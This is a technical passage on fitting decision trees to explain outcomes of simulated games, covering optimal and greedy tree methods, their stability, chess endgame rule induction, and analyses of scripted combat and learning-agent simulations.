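- If A has more than 5 units and B more than 7, A does not win (15 settings, 12 correct).

The thresholds are where a staircase with very few steps comes closest to a diagonal line. Nothing special happens at 8 enemy units, although a reader could easily conclude that a large force runs into trouble at that point.

In *Capturing Expertise by Rule Induction*, Bloomfield gave ten points, labelled by whether X equals Y, to Expert-Ease, an early commercial program built on Quinlan's tree-fitting method. The program divided the plane into "yes" and "no" areas but could not arrive at the rule "X = Y".

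Rules that depend on a count have the same problem. If an attacker wins when at least three of five advantages hold, an exact tree that tests each advantage separately needs 39 nodes, 20 of them leaves, whereas a tree that tests the number of advantages needs only three nodes. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, describe decision diagrams, which are similar to trees but have branches that can merge. A diagram for the five advantages needs only nine questions, because it can merge branches where the attacker has the same number of advantages so far, regardless of which ones.

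Whether a short rule exists therefore depends on the features. A large tree may describe a complicated game, or a simple one recorded with the wrong features. Adding every conceivable feature is a poor remedy, though. Fourteen inputs have 91 pairwise differences, and each one gives the fitting program another chance to find a split that looks good by luck. The difference may also be the wrong combination. If A needs more than twice B's units to win, the analyst needs the ratio, and a tree on $A-B$ must again approximate the boundary in steps. Knowledge of the game is the best guide to which combinations to try.

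### A rule that greedy fitting misses

Even when a small exact tree exists, the usual fitting method may not find it. The method is greedy, meaning it picks the question that helps most at each step without considering what later questions could add.

Suppose a simulated game places the attacker and the defender independently at random, each at the north or south gate. The attacker wins exactly when they are at different gates, which means exactly one of the conditions "the attacker is at the north gate" and "the defender is at the north gate" is true. In 1,000 games, each of the four combinations comes up about 250 times.

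The attacker wins half of all games, so the Gini impurity is 0.5. Splitting on either the attacker's gate or the defender's gate gives two groups in which the attacker still wins half the games, so the impurity stays at 0.5. But a tree that splits on one gate and then, on both branches, on the other has 7 nodes and classifies every game correctly.

If the analyst requires any real decrease in impurity, the program stops before its first question. Without that requirement, it continues but chooses questions nearly at random. If the records also contain 18 irrelevant yes-or-no features, only chance differences separate the 20 possible first questions, and the program has about a 1 in 10 chance of starting with a gate. Growing a large tree and pruning it afterwards helps only if the large tree includes a question about a gate.

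Such patterns are likely in games between opponents, because the relation between the two sides' positions often matters. Adding a "same gate" feature would again reduce the tree to 3 nodes, but the analyst would have to think of that feature.

### Optimal trees

Optimal-tree methods compare whole trees instead of one question at a time. Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues (2025), in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees*, use a standard objective, which adds a fixed charge $\lambda$ for each of the tree's $L$ leaves to the share of cases it gets wrong:

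$$C(T) = \text{error rate}(T) + \lambda L.$$

In the game with two gates, a tree with no questions has an objective value of $0.5+\lambda$ and the exact tree has a value of $4\lambda$, so the exact tree's value is lower whenever $\lambda$ is below one sixth. A method that finds the true minimum will therefore choose the exact tree at any reasonable penalty, even though the tree's first question doesn't reduce the error by itself.

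Finding the smallest tree is hard in general. The proof usually cited for this is by Laurent Hyafil and Ronald Rivest, who showed in 1976 that constructing optimal binary decision trees is NP-hard. An algorithm that solved every case quickly would also solve a huge family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. As Koch, Strassle and Tan (2023) point out in *Properly learning decision trees with queries is NP-hard*, Hyafil and Rivest's proof concerns trees whose questions can be more complicated than checking the value of a single variable.

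Koch, Strassle and Tan's own theorem is closer to the problem of explaining an agent, because it covers an analyst who can query the system on any input, as one can with a policy, and wants the smallest possible tree. They start from the known hard problem of finding the fewest points in a network that touch every link. From the network they build a function whose basic version outputs 1 only when exactly two inputs are on and they represent the ends of a link. If a few points touch every link, the function has a small tree, and otherwise every tree for it is large. Anyone who could always find the smallest tree could therefore solve the network problem. The result holds even if the tree may be wrong on a small fixed share of cases. *Superconstant Inapproximability of Decision Tree Learning* (2024) shows that the problem remains hard even when the tree need only be within a constant factor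 of the smallest size.

These theorems are about the worst case, and small trees are often manageable. Arslan and colleagues note that recent solvers typically find optimal trees of limited size for real data sets in seconds. Many of these solvers use dynamic programming. Once the top question is fixed, the best subtree on the left doesn't depend on the one on the right, so the solver can work on each side separately. Asking about units and then sensors isolates the same games as asking about sensors and then units, so the solver stores its answer for each group of games and reuses it. It also drops any partial tree that already scores worse than the best complete one.

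The number of possible thresholds is usually a bigger obstacle than the number of games. *ArborEnum* (Heile, McTavish et al., 2026) cites an estimate of $8.4 \times 10^{18}$ possible trees of depth 4 with only 20 yes-or-no features. A single feature measured on a fine scale can supply thousands of thresholds, so many solvers consider only a few per feature. Designed simulations have an advantage because the analyst chooses the settings. The base-capture game in the previous section, for example, has only 18 candidate questions.

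Larger problems still require compromises. *Anytime Optimal Decision Tree Learning with Continuous Features* (2026) warns that a dynamic-programming search stopped early can leave a lopsided tree that is worse than a greedy one. Vidal and Ferry describe SPLIT, which searches exactly near the top of the tree and fits greedily near the leaves. SPLIT would easily solve the game with two gates if its exact search covered two levels. For deep trees on large data sets, *A Moving-Horizon Approximate Branch-and-Reduce Method for Deep Classification Trees* (2026) gives up exactness and refines the branches step by step.

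Optimal trees are usually only modestly more accurate than greedy ones. Vidal and Ferry report that several studies found improvements of a few percentage points on new data. The difference in size can be greater. Arslan and colleagues note that a greedy tree can be arbitrarily larger than the optimal one.

A tree is optimal only for the features, objective and games it was given. Even an optimal tree needs 19 leaves to compare A with B. Minimizing the number of errors also gives no reason to add a split whose two leaves have the same label, even if their win rates differ, so squared error is a better target for an analyst interested in win rates. Exact solvers also exist for squared error, and *RS-ORT* (2025) cites one that handles 2 million samples.

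### Small changes in the data

When two questions are almost equally good, changing a few games can change which one the tree uses, and everything below it may then change too. Bloomfield found that a single extra example could make Expert-Ease produce a substantially different rule, with tests on attributes the earlier rule had not used.

Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022), in *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, work out how many cases it takes to choose reliably between two trees. Let $d$ be the observed difference in their average loss and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of that difference from case to case. For a second sample of the same size to favour the same tree with 95% probability, the sample size must satisfy

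$$n > \frac{2 \times 1.645^2\,\sigma^2}{d^2}.$$

Suppose two outcome trees differ in accuracy by one percentage point, and in 10% of games exactly one of them is right. Then $\sigma^2$ is about 0.1 and the analyst needs about 5,400 games. If the accuracies differ by a tenth of a point, the analyst needs about 540,000.

Their experiments show how unstable a surrogate can be even when the system it imitates stays the same. They trained one model on medical data, then selected a surrogate tree of depth 3 or less 100 times, each time using new synthetic cases labelled by that model. Two trees counted as having the same structure if they split on the same features in the same places, whatever the thresholds. With samples of 1,000 cases, the most common structure appeared in 44% of runs on mammography data and only 11% on breast cancer data. When the procedure could enlarge its samples to as many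 as 100,000 cases, the figures rose to 100% and 94%. The breast cancer trees mostly split on the radius, perimeter or area of cell nuclei, which are nearly the same information.

Surrogate trees can agree closely with a model and still differ in structure from one fit to the next. In *Approximation Trees*, Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018) fitted five-layer trees to one fixed model 100 times at each of three limits: 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 synthetic cases per question. The trees agreed with the model about 95% of the time on average, and raising the limit barely improved that. But all 100 trees had the same structure only at the largest limit.

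A tree that replaces the model explains its own predictions even if its rules are partly due to chance, but a tree meant to explain the model should come out the same when the fitting is repeated.

Stable rules are easier to achieve for action trees than for outcome trees, because querying a policy takes much less computation than playing out games. *Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-box Machine Learning Models* (2022) chooses each split by repeatedly drawing fresh samples from the region that a node covers, finding the best split for each sample, and keeping the most common one. This does not account for changes in the agents themselves. If retraining them from a different random start leads to different play, the rules may rightly change too.

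### Many good trees

More data can't always settle which tree to report, because many different trees may be almost equally good on the same games. Researchers call this the Rashomon effect, and the collection of nearly optimal trees a Rashomon set. If $T^*$ is the optimal tree and $\varepsilon$ the tolerance, the set contains every tree up to the chosen depth with

$$C(T) \le (1+\varepsilon)\,C(T^*).$$

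The base-capture tree has three leaves and an error rate of 20%, so with a penalty of 0.01 per leaf its penalized error is 0.23. If no tree has a lower penalized error, a tolerance of 5% raises the limit to 0.2415, and any other three-leaf tree with at most 211 errors in 1,000 games belongs to the set of near-optimal trees. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of 11 errors in a single batch of games.

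Arslan and colleagues say that with ten features and a depth of four, a Rashomon set may hold more than $10^{12}$ trees. Their program lists the trees from best to worst, so an analyst can stop after the first hundred. Heile and colleagues store the set as a compact graph and allow every threshold in the data. On bike-sharing data with 279 possible thresholds, their exact method took 23 minutes for trees of depth 5, while Arslan and colleagues' program took 24 hours. On a data set with 174,581 thresholds, no exact method finished within 100 hours and 128 gigabytes of memory, but an approximate version took about a minute.

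Rounding features to a few thresholds makes the search faster but can hide alternative trees. As Heile and colleagues added thresholds, the important features usually appeared early, but in some data sets new ones still appeared late in the run. The number of cases on which good trees disagree took longer to stabilize.

An analyst reading rules off a tree can learn the most from what the members of a Rashomon set have in common. If every good tree splits on the number of attacking units, that is much stronger evidence than a single tree that does so. If half of them split on sensor range and the other half on sensor count, the analyst should say that the games don't distinguish between the two. *Largest Rashomon sets of decision trees for robust contextual optimization* (2026) checks whether a decision holds up across all the near-optimal trees without listing them.

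An analyst without such software can still do simpler checks. One is to remove a feature and refit the tree. If accuracy on fresh games falls from 77% to 76%, the feature is replaceable, however prominent it was in the original tree. If fresh games are impractical to generate, the analyst can refit the tree on many sets of games drawn with replacement from the records and report how often each question appears at the top. Printing two or three trees that start with different questions, along with their accuracies, also helps readers see how much depends on the choice of first question.

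Trees that look different may still make nearly the same predictions, so the analyst should compare the regions they describe as well as their questions. *Scenario Discovery via Rule Extraction* (Arzamasov and Böhm, 2019) proposes judging rules from simulations by their consistency, meaning how stable a rule is across data sets from the same simulation. One simple way to measure this is to take the rules from two data sets and divide the number of settings both rules cover by the number that at least one covers. Suppose one data set gives "the attacker wins with at least 16 units against sensors of at most 5 squares", which covers 25 settings, and another gives "at least 15 units against at most 4 squares", which covers 24. The rules share 20 of the 29 settings covered in total, so the overlap is 69%.

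Arzamasov and Böhm also tried to get stable rules from fewer simulations. They fitted a random forest (an average of many trees) to the runs they had, used it to label many new points, and extracted the rules from those points. This cut the number of runs they needed by 75% on average. However, the rules describe the forest, so any mistake the forest makes about the game carries over to them.

### Questions about weighted sums

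An oblique split compares a weighted sum of features with a threshold:

$$w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \cdots + w_mx_m \le t.$$

An oblique split with weights of 1 for A and −1 for B tests whether $A-B$ is at most 0. An oblique tree can therefore compare the forces using 3 nodes, without the analyst having to supply the difference. An ordinary split is the special case in which only one weight is nonzero.

Allowing oblique splits makes the search much larger. *CART-ELC* (2025) gives an upper limit of $2^m\binom{n}{m}$ distinct oblique splits of $n$ cases with $m$ features. For 1,000 games, the limit is about 2 million with two features and about $2.7 \times 10^{26}$ with ten, compared with at most 9,990 ordinary splits on ten features.

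The splits are also harder to read. "A has more units than B" is clear, but "0.4 times units minus 1.3 times sensor range plus 0.2 times speed is at most 2.7" is not. Each counts as one node, so counting nodes makes the second kind of tree look simpler than it is. *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (2025) notes that splits limited to two features can at least be drawn on a plane. A weighted sum can also be readable if people in the field already think in such sums. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) trains oblique trees as maintenance policies, whose weighted sums resemble the health index engineers already calculate for a bridge.

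Evidence for the value of oblique trees is mixed. *Proper decision trees* (2025) reports that they are often smaller and more accurate than ordinary trees, as one would expect when the true boundaries are slanted. In the thesis *Thinking Outside the Box*, ter Horst (2025) tested them on finding the conditions behind particular simulation results, the task closest to fitting outcome trees. He compared six oblique methods on invented shapes, then ran the best one against ordinary trees and two methods that search for box-shaped regions. The oblique method sometimes matched the others statistically, but its rules were consistently more fragmented and harder to understand. On a model of the European Union's energy transition, its complicated rules turned out to be essentially single-factor rules.

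The methods ter Horst tested all build trees greedily, and they don't limit each sum to its most informative features. His results are therefore evidence against those methods more than against oblique splits in general. He suggests that methods without these two limitations might do better.

An oblique tree may be most useful to a game analyst for discovering features. If it gives A and B roughly equal and opposite weights, the analyst can add $A-B$ to the records and fit an ordinary tree again. If the new tree is shorter and just as accurate on fresh games, the analyst can report it without the weighted sums.

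## Outcome trees for solved chess endings and scripted combat simulations

Chess endings show how much good features can improve an outcome tree, because a computer can work out the true result of every position. With only three or four pieces on the board, it works backwards from the positions where the game is over to all the others, assuming best play by both sides. The resulting table depends only on the rules of chess, not on luck or the habits of particular players. A tree fitted to the table can therefore be exactly right, and if the tree is hard to read, noise in the data isn't the cause.

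### A correct tree that a chess master couldn't read

In 1978 Donald Michie, an artificial intelligence researcher from Edinburgh, gave a class at Stanford a problem about the chess ending of king and rook against king and knight. The task was to decide whether the knight's side is "lost in two ply", meaning that whatever it plays, the rook's side can capture the knight or give checkmate on the next move. A ply is one move by one player. Ross Quinlan, a visiting professor, also tried the problem, and his program grew into ID3, the tree-fitting method he later described in *Induction of Decision Trees*.

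Quinlan then worked on the three-ply version, in which the rook's side moves first. According to Michie (1985), in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, chess masters can need half a minute to judge such a position and occasionally get it wrong. Quinlan described each position by 49 features. ID3 fitted a tree to a small working set of positions, tested it on the others, added some of those it got wrong to the working set and started again with a new tree. The final tree had 177 nodes and was built from 715 positions. The process took 34 seconds on a Cyber 172 computer, not counting the human work of devising the features. The tree ran five times as fast as the best search program Quinlan could write for the same task, which had taken him months.

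The tree was accurate, but a chess master who looked at it could not understand any part of it. Michie called this "a total blackout". His laboratory had the same experience with other chess material, and industrial colleagues reported it in circuit-board fault finding and process control. He thought opaque programs might be tolerable in some uses, but not in controlling nuclear power stations. His evidence, the reactions of experts shown the trees, is weaker than a controlled trial with readers, but a complete failure to understand is hard to attribute to chance.

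Part of the trouble is that trees repeat themselves. Gaines, in *Structured and Unstructured Induction with EDAGs*, redraws a tree that ID3 produced for a smaller rook-and-knight problem with seven features and 647 cases. The tree has 20 leaves. Its content fits into one statement: the knight's side is safe unless its king, its knight and the rook are in line, the rook bears on both the king and the knight, and at least one condition in each of these pairs holds:

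- The distance from king to knight is 3, or the distance from the knight to the enemy king is 1.
- The distance from king to rook is 2 or 3, or the distance from the rook to the enemy king is 1.

A tree can't represent the two pairs separately. It has to repeat the second pair's tests under every branch that satisfies the first, so one rule looks like several. Gaines avoids this with exception graphs, which start from a default conclusion ("safe"), list the exceptions to it, and let branches merge. In this problem the default covers 613 of the 647 cases.

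### Splitting the problem into named parts

Alen Shapiro, who worked with Michie at Edinburgh, kept the trees but made each one small. In *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems*, Shapiro (1983) wanted "brain-compatible" rules, which a person could understand and check by applying them mentally to a position. His harder test was king and pawn against king and rook, with White to move and the white pawn on a7, one step from becoming a queen. White wins 129,825 of the 209,718 such positions (62%). The chess masters he consulted thought nobody could write down a complete rule, because players can't consciously inspect most of what they know.

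His method, structured induction, works from the top down:

1. A chess expert names the sub-problems that decide the result, such as whether Black has a way to delay the pawn.
2. For each sub-problem, the expert chooses a few features and supplies example positions with their answers.
3. ID3 fits a small tree to the examples, and the expert adds more examples wherever the tree goes wrong.
4. The answer to each sub-problem then serves as a single feature in the tree above it.

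Danny Kopec, a former Scottish champion, supplied examples. Gaines reports that each tree used at most seven features, and that a programmer had to be able to compute each feature with no more than a screenful of code. The finished solution has nine trees, 36 basic features and 122 nodes. The top tree can be put into words. White wins if it can safely capture the rook. Otherwise, White wins only if none of these obstacles is present:

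- A black piece controls the square where the pawn would become a queen.
- White is in stalemate.
- Black has a simple way to delay the pawn.
- Black has a good threat of a delayed skewer, an attack on one piece that exposes another behind it.

A chess player can follow this and look at the tree for skewers only when a position calls for it. The whole solution isn't much smaller than Quinlan's 177-node tree. The two endings differ, but the comparison suggests that total node count is a poor measure of readability. It probably matters more that each of Shapiro's trees is small and covers a concept that already has a name.

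Shapiro also reports that the features reduce the ending's 209,718 positions to 3,196 distinct combinations, since a tree cannot distinguish positions with the same feature values. ID3 needed only 175 of those combinations to build a single tree that classified every position correctly. For king and pawn against king, which masters find almost trivial, it needed 304 examples out of 2,412 combinations. The number of examples a tree needs therefore depends on how well the features suit the problem and is a poor measure of how hard people find the game.

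Gaines later returned to the same ending to see whether the expert's division into sub-problems was necessary. He gave all 3,196 combinations to his own program, Induct, without dividing the problem. It produced an exception graph about as simple as the one he had assembled from Shapiro's nine parts, with largely the same structure at the top. The two graphs handled 53 rare cases differently, and he wanted chess experts to examine those. He explains the similarity by saying that although the expert was absent, "his or her knowledge was still present in the attributes used". An attribute such as "White can safely capture the rook" already encodes a good deal of chess knowledge.

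Gaines finds the nine trees fairly difficult to understand one by one and incomprehensible when combined into a single structure, whereas Shapiro presents them as understandable rules. These are personal judgements, and only experiments with readers could settle the disagreement. The finding about features is more useful to an analyst of simulated games, because a game log usually contains coordinates and counts, which somebody who knows the game has to turn into features that mean something to a player.

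### Battles between scripted forces

Most games are too large to solve, so an analyst has to play them, and the results depend on how the players behave. Combat simulations without learning agents are an intermediate case, because a programmer sets the behaviour of both sides in advance and it doesn't change between runs. Military analysts often study such simulations by data farming, which means running them with many carefully chosen combinations of inputs and looking for patterns in the results.

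The missile battles of Kesler and colleagues are a good test of what a tree can recover, because a known equation lies behind them. Two fleets, A and B, fire at each other simultaneously. In the original version, by the naval officer Wayne Hughes, the number of ships that B loses is

$$\Delta B = \frac{\alpha A - zB}{x},$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the numbers of ships, $\alpha$ is the number of attacking missiles per ship on side A, $z$ is the number of defensive missiles per ship on side B, and $x$ is the number of hits that put a ship of side B out of action. Losses can't go below zero or above the size of the fleet. If A has 12 ships with three missiles each, and B has 12 ships with one defensive missile each and needs three hits per ship, B loses (36 − 12)/3 = 8 ships. Michael Armstrong's later version, the one that Kesler and colleagues simulated, makes it a matter of chance whether each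 missile works and how much damage each hit does.

Their tree predicts the average number of ships that B loses at a design point rather than a winner. Its main groups are as follows.

| Conditions | Share of design points | Mean ships lost by B |
|---|---|---|
| All battles | 100% | 5.3 |
| A fires 2 missiles per ship | 35% | 2.6 |
| A fires 2 missiles per ship, B has 2 defensive missiles per ship | 18% | 1.4 |
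| A fires 3 or 4 missiles per ship | 65% | 6.8 |
| A fires 4 missiles per ship, each with at least a 73% chance of a hit, and has at least 13 ships | 10% | 11 |

The leaf with the lowest losses is in the third row, and the leaf with the highest is in the last. The upper part of the tree mostly concerns A's attacking power. The size of B's own fleet appears only in two nodes near the bottom, which together cover 8% of the design points. All of this agrees with the equation, and a reader can see it from the tree in a minute.

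### Features that a small tree leaves out

The tree omits two influential inputs, the accuracy of B's defensive missiles and the average damage each hit does to B's ships. Kesler and colleagues also fitted a regression that predicts B's losses from a weighted sum of inputs and products of inputs. With ten terms, it accounts for 90% of the variation in losses. According to its estimates, raising the accuracy of B's defensive missiles from 50% to 100% saves B about 2.8 ships on average, as much as giving every ship a second defensive missile. Raising the damage per hit from its lowest to its highest setting costs B about 2.7 ships. The tree does include B's fleet size, although doubling it from 9 to 18 ships changes B's losses by only about 1.7 ships.

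The way a tree chooses its questions explains much of this. For a numerical target, the earlier formula for win shares applies without the factor of 2 and with the group means $m_L$ and $m_R$ in place of the shares, so a question lowers the average squared error by

$$\frac{n_L n_R}{n^2}(m_L - m_R)^2.$$

B's ships carry either one or two defensive missiles. A question about that number separates the two settings completely, so the group means differ by the full 2.8 ships and the error falls by about 0.25 × 2.8² = 1.96. Accuracy has the same total effect, but it varies evenly between 50% and 100%. The best single question, whether it is above 75%, compares groups that average 62.5% and 87.5%, which is half of the full range. The group means then differ by about 1.4 ships, and the error falls by about 0.25 × 1.4² = 0.49, a quarter as much. The question about A's missiles at the top of the tree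 lowers the error by about 4.0, so accuracy is still far from being chosen when the tree stops growing.

An input that is absent from a small tree may therefore still matter a great deal. Telling B's commanders that the accuracy of their defensive missiles was irrelevant would be bad advice, even though it is consistent with the tree. Fitting a regression to the same records is an easy way to find such inputs, since a weighted sum captures gradually accumulating effects well.

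A list of importance scores is a less reliable check. The program that fitted the tree ranks the damage per hit to A's ships, and the variability of that damage, above both missing inputs. Neither damage input can affect B's losses, because both fleets fire at the same moment and damage to A's ships comes too late to reduce A's salvo. They probably rank higher because the program also raises an input's score when a question about it would happen to divide the cases in roughly the same way as the chosen question. An input that isn't in the tree can score only through such overlaps, so the order of the low-ranked inputs means very little.

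The inputs that matter also depend on the outcome being predicted. Kesler and colleagues ran a second analysis on the exchange ratio, which is the share of B's fleet lost divided by the share of A's fleet lost. Values above 1 favour A. They included the ratio of the two fleets' sizes as an input this time, and it was by far the strongest predictor. The number of attacking missiles on B's ships came next, though it has no effect on B's losses. A reader who saw only the tree for B's losses could conclude that the size of B's fleet hardly matters, when relative fleet size matters most to which side does better.

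### A simulated guerrilla attack

The agents in *Generating Hypotheses on Fighting the Global War on Terrorism* move and choose targets themselves, but they follow simple fixed rules. In the paper, Lucas, Sanchez and two colleagues recreate a real skirmish from the autumn of 1999, in which 11 guerrillas attacked a Turkish tank platoon on a hilltop before dawn. One of those colleagues, Arif Ipekci, had commanded the platoon. Each agent in the MANA simulator has numerical settings that control, for example, how strongly it tends to stay near comrades or advance on the enemy.

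The main scenario was simulated 100 times for each of 513 combinations of 22 settings, giving 51,300 battles. Two CART trees, each with 13 leaves, were fitted to the results, one to predict the share of attackers killed and the other the share of defenders killed. The tree for attackers killed uses only four of the 22 settings: the stealth of the main attacking group, its speed, its size, and the stealth of its two scouts. Among the stealthiest attackers, 88% died if they were very slow and 10% if they were not. The tree's typical error is about 8 percentage points, which is good for so few settings. The tree for defenders killed uses seven settings and has a typical error of about 13 points.

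Every setting in both trees describes the attackers, so Lucas and colleagues suggest that better detection of guerrillas may help the defenders more than extra firepower. But 16 of the 22 settings described the attackers, which makes the finding a little less striking. Four settings picked at random would all describe the attackers about a quarter of the time, and seven would about 7% of the time. The result also depends on how widely each setting was varied, since one that varies only slightly can't have much effect. The simulated defenders also never adapt. A real platoon that kept losing to stealthy attackers would presumably change its patrols, which might make stealth less valuable.

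Lucas and colleagues checked the settings that the trees left out, using a model that sums many trees and scores each setting by its contribution. For attackers killed, the four settings in the tree ranked highest, and the top defender setting, the infantry's chance of killing with a single shot, ranked sixth. For defenders killed, the top 13 settings all described the attackers. These rankings make it less likely that the small trees left out an important property of the defenders, at least within the ranges tested.

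Some of the thresholds are artifacts of the software. The tree for attackers killed splits on speed four times, at values between 100 and 106, because of a sudden jump in how MANA calculates movement. These splits describe the simulation correctly but are useless as advice about guerrillas. When several thresholds fall close together for no obvious tactical reason, an analyst should check the simulator's code before looking for a military explanation.

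### Did blue win, and if not, why?

In *Using Machine Learning for Battle Management Analysis*, MacAllister, Rupp and colleagues (2021) asked these two questions about an air battle in which blue fighters defend a target against red attackers. They simulated 4,000 battles with random numbers of older and newer fighters on each side, random missile loads, and one of two scripted levels of aggression. They summarised each battle with about 430 measurements. Instead of a single tree, they used a random forest, which gives each feature an importance score.

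Blue won 69% of the battles, and the forest was not always more accurate than predicting a blue win every time.

| Information given to the forest | Battles | Accuracy | Always predicting blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting forces of both sides | All | 84.3% | 69% |
| Starting forces of blue only | All | 63.6% | 69% |
| Blue only, without its number of newer fighters | All | 67.0% | 69% |
| Blue only, without its number of newer fighters | Blue on low aggression | 73.1% | 71% |
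| Blue only, without its number of newer fighters | Blue on medium aggression | 55.6% | 66% |
| Full set of measurements | All | 85.2% | 69% |

The forest given both sides' starting forces clearly learned something, and its highest importance score went to the number of newer red fighters. Unless the test battles had a very different mix of results, three of the four forests given only blue's forces would have done better by ignoring their inputs. One of those three gave the number of newer blue fighters an importance of 0.61, far above any other feature, yet accuracy rose when the analysts removed it. An importance score reflects how heavily a forest relies on a feature, even if that feature doesn't help it predict new battles.

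The study's pairing of wins with more short-range missiles is weak evidence for loading more of them, because it may not separate the load on each fighter from the number of fighters. After removing the number of newer fighters, MacAllister and colleagues found that short-range missiles scored highest. They note that the scores don't show whether more missiles are better or worse, so they compared wins with losses and found that blue usually had more short-range missiles when it won. They therefore recommended loading more. But the top-scoring features appear to be total numbers of missiles, which rise with the number of fighters as well as the load on each one. The loads per fighter scored only about half as much. Running pairs of battles with the same fighters and different loads would separate the two explanations.

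Using all the measurements raised accuracy by less than one percentage point over using only the 15 features that described both sides' starting forces. The ratio of blue to red fighters had the highest score, much as the ratio of fleet sizes was the main influence on the exchange ratio in the salvo battles. The ratio of red to blue losses, one of the added measurements, had the second-highest score, but it is available only after the fighting and so reveals much of the result.

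A small tree would have given a direction and a threshold for each feature, which the forest's scores can't do, but it would probably have been less accurate and its rules less stable. Analysts can fit both and measure how much less accurate the tree is.

### Searching for one box at a time

Sometimes an analyst cares about only one result, such as the battles that a strong defender unexpectedly loses. In scenario discovery, the analyst labels the simulated runs by whether they produced that result, then looks for a simple description of the inputs behind the runs that did, as in the flood-defence example earlier. *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery* (ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel, 2026) traces the method to the RAND Corporation in the early 2000s, where researchers wanted to find the conditions under which a policy would fail, without first having to agree on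 how likely those conditions were.

CART can supply the description, but the most widely used method is PRIM, the Patient Rule Induction Method. PRIM searches for a box, meaning a range for each of a few inputs, in which the runs of interest are concentrated. It starts with a box that contains every run and repeatedly removes a thin slice from one side, choosing the slice whose removal most raises the concentration. It then tries adding slices back in case it has removed too much.

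In the invented base-capture game from earlier, the attacker has 11 to 20 units, the defender's sensors reach 1 to 10 squares, and the attacker wins 400 of 1,000 games. Suppose the attacker's chance of winning is constant within each of the tree's three regions: 20% with at most 15 units, 90% with more than 15 units against sensors that reach up to 5 squares, and 30% with more than 15 units against longer-range sensors. PRIM first removes the games with the fewest attacking units, one unit count at a time, and then those with the longest sensor ranges.

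| Games left in the box | Number of games | Attacker wins | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 400 | 40% | 100% |
| At least 12 units | 900 | 380 | 42% | 95% |
| At least 16 units | 500 | 300 | 60% | 75% |
| At least 16 units, sensors up to 9 squares | 450 | 285 | 63% | 71% |
| At least 16 units, sensors up to 5 squares | 250 | 225 | 90% | 56% |

Density is again the share of games in the box that the attacker won, and coverage is the share of all attacker wins that the box contains. PRIM ends at the same region as the tree's leaf for attacker wins, but it also produces a series of larger boxes along the way. An analyst who would rather cover 75% of the wins than have a very reliable rule can stop at 16 units and leave sensors out. To look for another box, the analyst removes the 250 games already covered and runs PRIM on the rest. The attacker won 175 of the remaining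 750 games (23%), and the best region left has a density of only 30%, so a second box would add little.

CART divides the games faster than PRIM does. Its first split on units separates them into two groups, and every later split falls within one of those groups. PRIM removes only a thin slice at a time, so a poor early choice does less harm. However, CART needs no decisions from the analyst along the way, and it accounts for every game, including the ones the defender wins. Ter Horst and colleagues cite a 2008 comparison by Robert Lempert and colleagues, who found that CART typically makes many splits, which makes its results harder to interpret, and that choosing the best immediate split can make it miss the overall pattern.

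PRIM shares some of CART's weaknesses. Its boxes have sides parallel to the axes, so it also needs several of them to describe "A has more units than B". It is also greedy. In the game where the attacker wins whenever the two sides are at different gates, removing all the games at one of the attacker's gates leaves the win rate at 50%, and so does removing those at one of the defender's, so PRIM, like CART, gains nothing at first by starting with a gate.

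Nobody has shown that any one of the methods is better in general. Ter Horst and colleagues found four earlier comparisons of scenario-discovery methods, but these mostly used their own test problems and measures, so their results are hard to combine. To fix this, they propose eight standard shapes with known boundaries, to which an analyst can add blurred edges and irrelevant inputs. Their own trial doesn't settle which method is better, because it mainly tested the oblique method from ter Horst's thesis.

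They also repeat the scenario planner Peter Schwartz's advice to present at most three or four regions, each built around two or three uncertainties. The base-capture tree, with three leaves, meets that standard, but the skirmish trees have 13 leaves each. An analyst briefing a commander on the skirmish trees would have to pick out the few leaves that mattered or run PRIM on the outcome of most concern.

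## Outcome trees for games between learning and searching agents

In the salvo battles and the hilltop skirmish, programmers wrote the behaviour of both sides, so it could change only if somebody edited the simulation. A learning agent gets its behaviour from training, which can turn out differently each time. A searching agent chooses each move during play by looking ahead, so its behaviour depends on how much time it has. An outcome tree for such agents describes games between particular players, and its rules may fail if either player changes.

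### Two fleets that learn to predict each other

Outcome trees for games in which both sides learn are rare. Li, Mitra and Epureanu (2019), in *Analysis of the Synergy between Modularity and Autonomy*, fitted some to a simulated contest between two fleets of autonomous military vehicles. One fleet is conventional and the other is modular, so it can swap parts between vehicles and turn a transport into a combat vehicle. In each mission the defender sends out a convoy that needs enough firepower and carrying capacity, and the attacker tries to disrupt it. Each side chooses one of ten strategies, which differ in convoy strength.

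The fleets first choose strategies at random. The records from this stage train models that each fleet then uses to predict the other's choice and make its own. Li and colleagues fitted their trees only to the later stage of 20 simulated three-year games, with one tree for each fleet in each role. The trees split on the strategies chosen, and each node shows the number of missions won and lost. The main splits were on attack strategy 2 and defence strategy 5.

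These trees are harder to interpret than trees about starting conditions, because the fleets chose their strategies in response to each other. The modular fleet tends to use attack strategy 1, the weakest, when it predicts a weak defence. If it wins those missions, the wins are due largely to the correct prediction. An example table in the same study shows attack strategy 1 winning every time against defence strategy 1, 89% of the time against strategy 2, 47% against strategy 3 and never against strategy 10, so a commander who used it regardless of the opponent would do badly. The random stage probably shows more fairly what each strategy achieves, and comparing trees from the two stages would show what learning changed.

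Against a well-prepared defence, the modular fleet won 46.9% of its attacks and the conventional fleet won 33.9%. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the modular fleet's flexibility in attack. But the two fleets only played each other, so each attacked a different type of defender. The difference may reflect how well the modular fleet attacks, how well it defends, or both. Games between two conventional fleets would help separate these explanations.

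### A planning agent and a chaser

In the grid world of Acharya and colleagues, an agent collects fuel pods and tries to reach a goal before an adversary catches it. Only the agent appears to learn. It has learned a world model, a neural network that predicts where it and the adversary will be after each possible action. It also searches at every step, simulating many sequences of actions, ranking them by reward and taking the first action of the best sequence.

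Acharya and colleagues used two kinds of tree. The outcome tree uses only the starting state, and the strategy tree predicts what the agent is heading for next. The researchers fitted one version of each to real episodes and another to imagined episodes, which they generated by letting the agent play inside its world model. They tested all four trees on the same real episodes.

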